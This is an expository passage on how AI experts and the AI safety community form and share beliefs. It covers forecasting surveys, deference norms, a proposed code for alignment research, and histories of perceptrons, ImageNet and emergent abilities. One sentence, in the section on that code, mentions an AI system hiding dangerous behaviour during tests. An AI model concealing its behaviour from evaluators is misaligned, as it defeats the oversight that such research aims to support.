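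LEAP repeats some questions, so it can also show how opinions change as results arrive. In mid-2025 and in April and May 2026, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

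The two groups seem to have converged, which they had not done during four months of argument. New AI systems had appeared in the meantime, and the group that had expected less moved further, as we would expect if the new evidence caused the change. Superforecasters may also have moved because they had seen the experts' earlier forecasts, and the averages are consistent with both explanations. The change was also far from uniform, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

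The 2026 survey also asked for a shorter-term forecast, of how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures this length by the time a task takes human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the experts', with more than seven months to go. Together with the results of the 2022 tournament, this suggests that experts tend to underestimate progress on tests, though a single measurement could be unusually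 high.

The institute asked LEAP's experts for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the later 2050s. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore overstate the forecast.

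To answer the question, panelists must predict both what machines will do and what their colleagues will say. A panelist might expect a system to meet the definition in 2045, but expect five more years of argument before most of the panel admits it. For another LEAP question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Someone certain that progress will fall near the border between slow and moderate might expect 60% of the panel to choose slow and 40% to choose moderate. Her 40% is a prediction about her colleagues' choices, not the probability she gives to moderate progress. After readers pointed out an error involving this kind of question, the institute revised its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

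### What disagreement means for a dominant reading

The surveys and forecasts show that AI experts have not privately reached a consensus on whether present methods lead to AGI, how soon it might arrive or how dangerous it would be. Private agreement among experts therefore can't explain why one interpretation dominates, at least on these broadest questions. When a newspaper attributes a single opinion on them to "AI experts", it is probably describing the view of a majority, the views of the experts it happened to interview, or an answer to a narrower question.

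A mistaken impression of what colleagues believe can be enough to give an interpretation influence. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because she thinks the field does not value it and reviewers will reject her paper. If enough researchers make the same choice, few papers on the topic appear, which seems to confirm that the field does not value it. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the topic, so a survey of private opinions alone would miss it.

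An interpretation may also dominate in one part of a field and not in another. In 2022, 61% of NLP researchers in the United States thought that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. The figure was 58% among men and 37% among women. An American whose colleagues were mostly men could reasonably have concluded that the question was nearly settled, while a European with different colleagues concluded the opposite. Both would have been right about their own colleagues but wrong to assume that those colleagues represented the field.

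## Deference and its norms in AI safety and forecasting communities

People who worry about the long-term risks of AI have argued openly for years about how much they should rely on one another's opinions. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to the related rationalist community, which is interested in how to reason well. AI timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, are a common topic on two of their main online meeting places, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Few people have the time or knowledge to produce their own timeline, so most have to rely at least partly on other people's.

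### Whom forum users follow

In October 2022, 91 users of the two forums answered a survey asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The top two answers, each at least twice as common as any of the rest, were the respondent's own "inside view" (the forums' term for a judgment based on one's own understanding of a question) and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had forecast advanced AI by comparing the computation used to train AI systems with that of the human brain. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the *AI 2027* scenario), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving extra weight to first choices did not change the overall pattern.

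These five leading names amount to three sources under the organisers' grouping. The organisers thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so they also counted them as one cluster. They grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, and left Kokotajlo on his own.

The many respondents who named themselves may not have formed their views independently either. One reader suggested that people like to say they have an inside view because it is "cool". One respondent could not remember naming themselves but thought it likely, and later doubted that the answer would have been true. The view that had felt like their own was partly confusion and partly beliefs picked up from "hanging around a group of people". The respondent had absorbed Cotra's dates and Kokotajlo's much earlier ones, despite having doubts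 about how the two forecasters had reached them.

The survey is weak evidence about anyone except the people who took it. Respondents chose to take part, and even a random sample of 91 would leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points on any percentage reported. The organisers did not ask how much weight respondents gave each source, or why. They also did not say how much checking makes a borrowed view one's own, so two people who had done the same amount of checking could have answered differently. The survey predates ChatGPT by a month and nobody appears to have repeated it, so forum users may follow quite different people now.

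### One forecast counted ten times

The survey accompanied a forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), which suggested that people might be treating one another's timelines as separate evidence when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, the community would become too confident, and groups of friends would settle on similar dates without good reason.

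A commenter on the post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of people further up the chain traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, so those who deferred were right, but their agreement was no more evidence for the claim than Hassabis's word alone. The commenter had forgotten what the milestone was, so readers can't check the story.

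Deference can also change a group's forecast. Suppose one well-known forecaster says 2030, and nine others, working separately, favour 2045. The average of the ten opinions is 2043.5. If each of the nine then hears the 2030 forecast and moves halfway towards it before reporting, they all report 2037.5. The average report is now 2036.75, nearly seven years earlier, although nobody has found any new evidence about AI. The well-known forecaster's opinion makes up 55% of that average instead of 10%, because it also makes up half of each of the other nine reports.

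Each of the nine may have acted sensibly, since someone who knows only her own forecast and one other, and considers them equally reliable, should average the two. But if all ten forecasters are equally reliable and make independent errors, the best combined estimate is the average of their private opinions, 2043.5. People who see only the reports would expect advanced AI almost seven years earlier than that. They would also see forecasts that span 7.5 years instead of 15, and might conclude that the question was nearly settled. Anyone who then moves towards the reported average and announces the result counts the first forecaster's opinion yet again.

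If the well-known forecaster knows much more than the rest, 2036.75 could be the better estimate. An outsider can decide how much extra weight to give her only if the other nine share the estimates they held before hearing hers.

### The dispute over deference

Most people would forecast AI badly on their own. In the existential-risk tournament of 2022, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant's, so most participants would have done better to adopt it. A good timeline also requires some knowledge of computing costs, training methods, business and regulation, which few people combine. A student choosing a career or a foundation awarding a grant has to act on some timeline, and has good reason to use the best one available, whoever produced it. Other work, such as fixing a faulty safety test, doesn't require an opinion about timelines. *Ideas for improving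 epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post that mostly argues for careful reasoning, concedes that people can perhaps do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters.

Critics of deference mostly object to its effect on the group. Besides the double counting, they fear that people who adopt others' conclusions stop producing new ideas. Adopted conclusions are also hard to revise. For example, a forecaster might expect advanced AI in 2040 because she thinks computer chips will keep getting cheaper at the present rate. If prices stop falling, she will change her forecast, but followers who remember only "2040" will not know that they should. The post on outreach describes newcomers who quickly end up in this position. They hear the arguments about AI risk, feel confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway.

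Even people who accept deference disagree about who deserves it. In one forum discussion, a critic argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI should carry almost no weight. The critic would defer to people with a good record on the same subject, people in professions that select strongly for being right, such as mathematics, people who keep making sound arguments, or honest people who are far more intelligent than the critic. The critic thought superforecasters did not qualify, partly because they had repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

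Another participant replied that nobody has a proven record across technology, regulation and the spread of AI through the economy, all of which matter to the larger questions. In this participant's view, a few people's success at forecasting benchmarks did not show how far to trust the rest of their worldview. The participant also pointed out that anyone who dismisses superforecasters for making bad arguments is relying on their own idea of a good argument. The critic accepted this last point but did not see it as a fault, since people have no other way to judge an argument.

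The tournament results support the narrower point about benchmarks, since forecasters' near-term accuracy was unrelated to how much they worried about catastrophe. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore a sound reason to defer to someone's forecast of next year's scores, but only weak grounds for deferring to them on human extinction.

People can also let someone else decide their opinions by reacting against that person. A commenter on the 2022 post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that deep learning can lead to AGI. Members who do not take Marcus seriously might become more confident that AGI is near when he expresses doubt. That would make sense only if he were more likely to express doubt when AGI was near than when it was far off. If he would express the same doubts in either case, the sensible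 response is to ignore them.

### Reporting an independent impression

The 2022 post proposed a norm that lets people defer without misleading anyone. People who give a timeline should say how they arrived at it and whom they relied on, and people who ask for one should ask about this too. The norm depends on separating a person's *independent impression* from their overall belief. An independent impression is what they would believe from the evidence they have examined, without considering other people's opinions. Their overall belief takes those opinions into account. In the example above, each of the nine forecasters would say, "My own estimate is 2045, but I trust the 2030 forecast equally, so overall I expect 2037 or 2038."

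An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments. The post's author explained to a commenter that someone who examines another person's argument and finds it convincing is not deferring, and can include it in their independent impression.

Explaining how one reached a belief can matter more than stating the belief. Suppose Tom puts the odds that a claim is true at 2 to 1, or 67%, and Maya puts them at 1 to 2, or 33%. Maya began at 1 to 6, then found evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Tom has not seen this evidence, and it is independent of his own. Unless Maya's low starting point reflected something else he should know, he should multiply his odds by three, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Her evidence should make him more confident even though she is more sceptical than he is. He could not have worked this out from her final figure alone,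 and the two might have settled on 50% instead.

In practice, the two beliefs are hard to keep apart. Another commenter on the 2022 post observed that people who hear a technical argument may believe they are weighing it when they are really trusting the speaker. They also hear only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on. A participant in a more recent discussion of timelines said they usually gave probabilities close to their own view, to avoid starting a chain of deference. But they found the two beliefs hard to separate because their own view had come from talking to many people. Fully accounting for others' opinions would have made their forecast somewhat later and less certain.

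Reporting only independent impressions has a drawback, because they are often less accurate than overall beliefs. A minister who wants one date for planning needs the overall belief, while a forecaster combining several people's judgments needs the impressions. Reporting both serves both purposes, but few people seem to do it. One commenter on the 2022 post had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to on timelines, and reported usually getting no answer.

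For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), one researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked for their independent impressions, based on their own understanding rather than deference to others. This request could remove only the deference that the experts were aware of.

The rules of forecasting websites can discourage honest reports, even though the sites reward accuracy. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that the scoring rule of one site, Good Judgment Open, was not "proper", meaning that forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believed. Tournaments on another site, Metaculus, paid only the top few entrants. Suppose 100 entrants all think an event has a 60% chance, and only the best score wins. If one entrant reports 95% while the rest report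 60%, she will win outright if the event happens, which she thinks is more likely than not. If she also reports 60%, she will only tie with everyone else.

Such prizes push forecasters away from the consensus, the opposite of what deference does. They also give entrants a reason to withhold useful information. With both prizes and deference, the published number differs from what the forecaster would believe on her own evidence. The sites may have changed their rules since 2021.

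### An outside study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with common values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups include effective altruists, people who study threats to humanity's survival, and "longtermists", who give great moral weight to the distant future. The study covers four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

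The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills responsibly. She joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about AI and humanity's future. The debates persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. The community that gave her the idea also supplies what she reads next and the people she discusses it with. She may encounter the same few arguments many times and count each repetition as further support.

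Money can strengthen this process. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was heavily funding the community. Some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. She and some of her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. If such advice is common, an outsider could mistake several endorsements from one community for independent ones, as can happen when people don't report their deference.

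Every academic field has its own training, meetings and grants, and describing them cannot show whether its members would have reached the same conclusions independently. AI safety differs mainly in how few people and funders connect its parts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. In 2022, the outside source whom forum users trusted most on timelines worked for Open Philanthropy. A researcher who agreed with her might have been persuaded, deferred to her judgment, or had a future grant application in mind, and others could not easily tell which.

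Disagreement can damage personal and professional relationships inside the community. Two researchers who criticised the methods used to study existential risk wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. People around them had disagreed about whether it should be published and whether funders would turn against them. This is their own account, and it does not show that any funder did, but a younger researcher who read it might well decide to keep quiet.

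The study's critics could make a similar point about how it was published. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Several of the papers had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers considered them too negative or too general. The editors saw this as pressure against criticism of the field, and they may have been right, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to notice a mistake.

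### How members answered

The study drew little debate on LessWrong. A user posted its abstract and introduction, and the post received three comments, one of them from the same user. The only criticism was that the text was hard to read and its main finding was unclear.

Members have responded in more detail to criticism from their own side. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about what mistakes the movement had made, but they commonly mentioned insularity and "not enough independent thought". Under the forum post *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, one reader responded to the criticisms one by one. The reader agreed that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive, and thought these researchers had overrated their own ideas about how to build AI, but defended jargon such as "x-risk", short for existential risk, as a useful name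 for a concept that would sound strange in any wording.

Another reader, responding to *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, thought the list of mistakes came from two camps complaining about each other. One camp wanted the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme. The other wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies and more focused on policy. If this reader was right, the community is less uniform, at least on strategy, than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. The two camps could still share more basic assumptions, such as the belief that AI might soon become powerful enough to threaten humanity.

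Some members defend the community's closeness because it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very slow for a field that changes so quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that he has to vet strangers who apply to his team but can simply message people he knows. These advantages matter especially to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. But close colleagues are also more likely to have read the same posts and made the same mistakes.

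### A code for alignment research

If people reported honestly when they were deferring to others, readers would see how few had checked a claim, but this would not produce any new checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code that would require new checks in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Navaie argues that this work needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research because it must show that dangerous behaviour will not occur, even in rare conditions and even if a system hides it during tests, and measuring average performance is not enough to show this.

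The code has eight principles and a scoring guide that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply to papers. One principle calls for independent verification, and another for a structured record of what remains uncertain. Because some safety findings could reveal commercial secrets or help people cause harm, the code sets out four levels of disclosure. Navaie claims that outsiders could more easily inspect and challenge a paper that meets the standards, not that such a paper proves a system safe.

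As a first test of whether the code is needed, Navaie looked for five practices in ten alignment papers.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

To count as independently verified, a paper had to cite a replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to make the system fail. None of the ten papers did, so the 95% confidence interval for the verification rate runs up to 28%, and Navaie concludes that verification cannot be common. The count is a poor measure of verification because a paper can hardly cite a replication of a new finding, although its authors could have arranged an audit before publication. Counting how many other teams have tested the claims in two-year-old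 papers would be more informative. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone and had no ordinary AI papers for comparison. A fuller study, with at least 30 alignment papers and a second coder, is under way.

In a separate trial on eight papers, raters who used the scoring guide agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore apply the guide consistently, but nobody has yet shown that claims in high-scoring papers hold up better than claims in other papers.

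Getting the norms adopted may be harder than scoring. A laboratory that was the only one to follow the code would publish more slowly than its rivals and reveal more of its own weaknesses, which Navaie treats as a coordination problem. The norm for timelines has a milder version of this problem, because a person who admits to copying Cotra's date sounds less impressive than one who just names a year. A conference or funder could remove the disadvantage by asking everyone for the same information.

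## Three episodes from the field's history: perceptrons, ImageNet and emergent abilities

Unlike a survey of what researchers believe at one moment, an old dispute can also show whether the dominant interpretation was right. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, fell out of favour around 1970, when many researchers treated a book of proofs about the simplest kind as if it applied to all of them. A contest in 2012 changed the minds of most computer vision researchers within about two years. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly, and they still disagree.

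### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Its builders train it by adjusting the strengths of its connections when it makes mistakes, rather than programming it with rules. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a network called the perceptron with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 version, which had 400 sensors in a square grid, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Training changed only the connections to the output units. If any setting of those connections could do a task, training was certain to find one after a finite number of adjustments.

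Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, preferred symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols using explicit rules. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections have severe limits.

The simplest example is the exclusive-or function. Suppose an output unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, w₁ or w₂, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

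w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

If both strengths are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on. Exclusive-or requires it to fire when exactly one input is on, which sets four conditions:

- with both inputs off, it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ θ;
- with only the first on, it must fire, so w₁ > θ;
- with only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ > θ;
- with both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

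Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

One "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a strength of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a strength of 1.

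| Inputs | Hidden unit (threshold 1.5) | Total reaching the output unit | Output (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | silent | 0 | silent |
| 1, 0 | silent | 1 | fires |
| 0, 1 | silent | 1 | fires |
| 1, 1 | fires | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | silent |

Network researchers knew all this before 1969. Minsky and Papert's theorems were more general and applied to perceptrons with intermediate units, like Rosenblatt's. Minsky and Papert asked how many sensors an intermediate unit would need to receive signals from as the grid grew. One task was parity, telling whether the number of active sensors is odd. With two sensors, parity is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that computing parity requires at least one intermediate unit that receives signals from every sensor in the grid. In the Mark 1, no intermediate unit received signals from more than 40 of the 400 sensors.

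Another task was to tell whether all the active sensors belong to a single figure, a property called connectedness. On a 100 by 100 grid, this requires units that each receive signals from many hundreds of sensors. Minsky and Papert thought a perceptron was interesting only if it could reach a decision by combining small pieces of local information, which it could not do for connectedness.

For perceptrons whose intermediate units each cover only a small patch of the grid, the proof about connectedness has the same form as the one about exclusive-or. A long figure in two separate pieces can be drawn so that changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves them separate. Let s be the total reaching the output unit for the original figure, and let the threshold be 0. The left change adds a to this total and the right change adds b. Since no patch covers both ends, making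 both changes adds a + b. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron must satisfy s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0, which is impossible for the same reason as in the exclusive-or proof.

### How a theorem became a verdict

Rosenblatt's side disputed what the theorems showed, not the theorems themselves. Minsky and Papert treated the theorems as evidence against the whole approach, and pointed out that ordinary computer programs could solve both problems using little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that the simple perceptron had only been a "temporary handhold" on the way to richer networks. He added that people are bad at the same tasks. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception doesn't need to either.

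Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had led another network project, told Olazaran that the theorems were largely irrelevant because his group already worked with more complex networks. However, by the mid-1960s nobody had found a good way to train a network with several adjustable layers, even though such a network could in principle compute exclusive-or and much else.

Minsky and Papert had proved nothing about whether such networks could learn, because their theorem covered a different kind. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

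Minsky and Papert also had a stake in the answer. Minsky and Rosenblatt had been schoolmates, and their quarrels at conferences drew audiences. After a 1958 press release, newspapers made extravagant claims about the perceptron that irritated other researchers and that Rosenblatt himself deplored. Minsky recalled that by 1965 network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines although the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had thought money was being wasted. The two camps competed directly, since ONR supported both and, according to Communications of the ACM, paid for some of Minsky's early work. This doesn't weaken the proofs, but it is a reason to give less weight to the guess about larger networks.

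According to the "official history", the proofs showed that further progress was impossible and researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and recognised authorities. People who worked on neural networks had not settled what the proofs meant.

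His thesis shows how the other side fell silent. By 1969 Widrow was applying his methods to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for its network project in 1966 and turned to building a robot, Shakey, with funds from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not raise the money for a large project, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Block's review remained the main reply from Rosenblatt's camp.

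Few other people were likely to check. Olazaran cites an informal estimate by the sociologist Bruno Latour that about 90% of people faced with a scientific paper give up on it and 9% accept its claims and use them, so hardly anyone works through it again. Minsky and Papert had spent years doing that with Rosenblatt's work. Testing their guess about larger networks would also have taken years, and would have required a training method that did not exist. Most people who repeated that neural networks had failed must therefore have relied on someone else's summary.

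But researchers also had practical reasons to leave, and much of the evidence for them comes from Olazaran's own interviews. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Yovits's colleague Marvin Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt did not promise the practical applications needed to justify such sums. Growth in US science funding had also slowed from about 1965.

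The decline began several years before the book was published, so the book cannot have started it. Its arguments may have contributed, because many were circulating by the mid-1960s. The failure to train larger networks also contributed.

Olazaran's method makes it hard to separate these causes. He follows sociologists who hold that one side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and therefore cannot explain why it ended. On that assumption, the lack of a training method could never be the main reason for the outcome, however serious the problem was. His evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the theorems were sound and network researchers were stuck, but the belief that larger networks had no future depended on the standing of the people who held it and on the fact that no one could test it.

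That test came in the 1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation. This method works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every layer accordingly. It needs units that respond gradually instead of switching on or off. Networks with hidden layers could then learn exclusive-or and much harder tasks, which showed that the guess was wrong.

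People told the history of perceptrons differently once the verdict on them changed. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version had cast him in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances". An exaggerated account still circulates. An essay on the website Triple Ampersand (2020) relates the common view that Minsky and Papert's book led to a decade and a half without AI research, although the symbolic research that Minsky favoured continued throughout.

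### ImageNet 2012: a hidden test and a wide margin

The rivalry continued after back-propagation. *Neurons spike back* (2018), a social history of AI, describes how the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised neural networks, until large datasets and faster computers let their supporters return. Around 2010, most computer vision researchers hand-designed the features a program should look for, such as edges at certain angles, and trained only a simple classifier to use them.

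In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their network was deep, meaning it had many layers, and convolutional, meaning it applied the same small detectors across the whole image. It learned its features from the photographs instead of using hand-designed ones.

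The organisers gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The teams' programs then labelled 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if none was right. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3%, and the next best team's was 26.2%.

The organisers kept the test labels secret and fixed the scoring rule in advance, so no team could train on the answers or choose a flattering rule afterwards. Luck was not a serious explanation for the margin of 10.9 percentage points either, because with 100,000 photographs chance would produce a difference of only a few tenths of a point. The previous year's winner had made errors on about 26% of photographs, so the best of the other methods had hardly improved.

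The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet photographs. Without those two, the team's error rate was 16.4%, so the extra data explains about one point of the margin.

Supporters of neural networks concluded that, with enough data and computing power, a deep network can learn better visual features than people can design. Sceptics suspected that the result was specific to this contest, which supplied far more labelled photographs than most tasks have and required programs only to identify what a photograph showed. At the workshop where the organisers presented the results, researchers argued about whether the gain would carry over to PASCAL VOC, an older contest in which programs must also locate each object.

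This disagreement was useful because it came with a specific test that could go against either side. About a year later, Ross Girshick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied a network trained on ImageNet to the PASCAL task and improved on the best previous score by more than 30% in relative terms. Girshick had earlier helped to develop one of the leading hand-designed methods, so he had little reason to favour the newcomers.

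Other groups could also check the result themselves. Krizhevsky released his code, and the network had taken less than a week to train on two graphics cards sold for video games. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, most teams entered deep convolutional networks, and the winning error rate fell below 12%. These entries were not fully independent, since the teams used the same training photographs and borrowed one another's designs. But each entry was scored against labels hidden from the teams, so a team needed a working network to score well.

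The ImageNet evidence was easier to reproduce than the evidence in the perceptron episode, and it addressed the question in dispute more directly. In 2013 a sceptic who wanted to know whether larger networks could learn could download a training method, whereas in 1969 they would have had to invent one first.

Social factors still contributed. The contest could settle the argument only because vision researchers had already accepted it as a fair measure of progress. Hinton was well known, and in early 2013 Google bought the company that he and his two students had founded. People who could not judge the method could see that a rich company believed in it. Researchers who switched to deep networks could expect to win contests, publish papers and find jobs. Many probably switched because the winners used them, without deciding why the method worked.

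The contest did not answer that question. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, so the result fits the view that neural networks had needed more data and faster chips. That gives some support to Yovits's opinion about Rosenblatt's hardware. A test on photographs also could not show that deep learning would suit the other branches of AI, where researchers later used it almost as heavily.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

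As developers built larger language models, average performance improved predictably with size, but scores on some tasks did not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

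"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives three-digit addition as an example. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. In another test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be responsible. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed with 540 billion.

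Wei and colleagues did not claim that a model must reach a fixed size to gain an ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where models with 137 and 175 billion had not, perhaps because its training data was better. But they suggested that still larger models might gain further abilities, and that risks might appear in the same way. If so, testing a small model would give little warning of what a larger one could do.

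"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also raised the main objection to its own findings, which was that many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer, and this could make steady improvement look like a jump. It reported that on six such tasks, the probability models gave to the right answers rose with model size even among small models whose scores stayed near zero. But it described this explanation as incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among given options.

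### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a theory that they could test. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words or numbers. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If its errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is about p multiplied by itself L times:

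exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the score changes as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% hardly changes the exact-match score, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement in per-token accuracy. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

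Small tests make the effect stronger. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 60% of tokens right has about a 55% chance of scoring zero, so it may seem to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for real models, but they needed it only to predict the general shape of the curve.

They then checked the predictions on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump when the researchers scored answers by exact match, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

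They also checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed abilities. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had listed. One of the two was exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. Finally, they produced artificial emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it, by inventing a harsh enough score.

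Schaeffer and colleagues used the multiple-choice result to answer Wei and colleagues' doubt. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. Its squared error, a smoother measure, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's answers with a measure based on squared error, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

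This part of the argument is less complete than the part about arithmetic. An all-or-nothing score explains why credit for one question changes abruptly. But the average over many questions will jump only if the model starts getting many of them right at about the same model size, and the choice of score does not explain why that would happen. The 92% figure would also be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two scoring methods anyway.

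### From a claim about metrics to a headline

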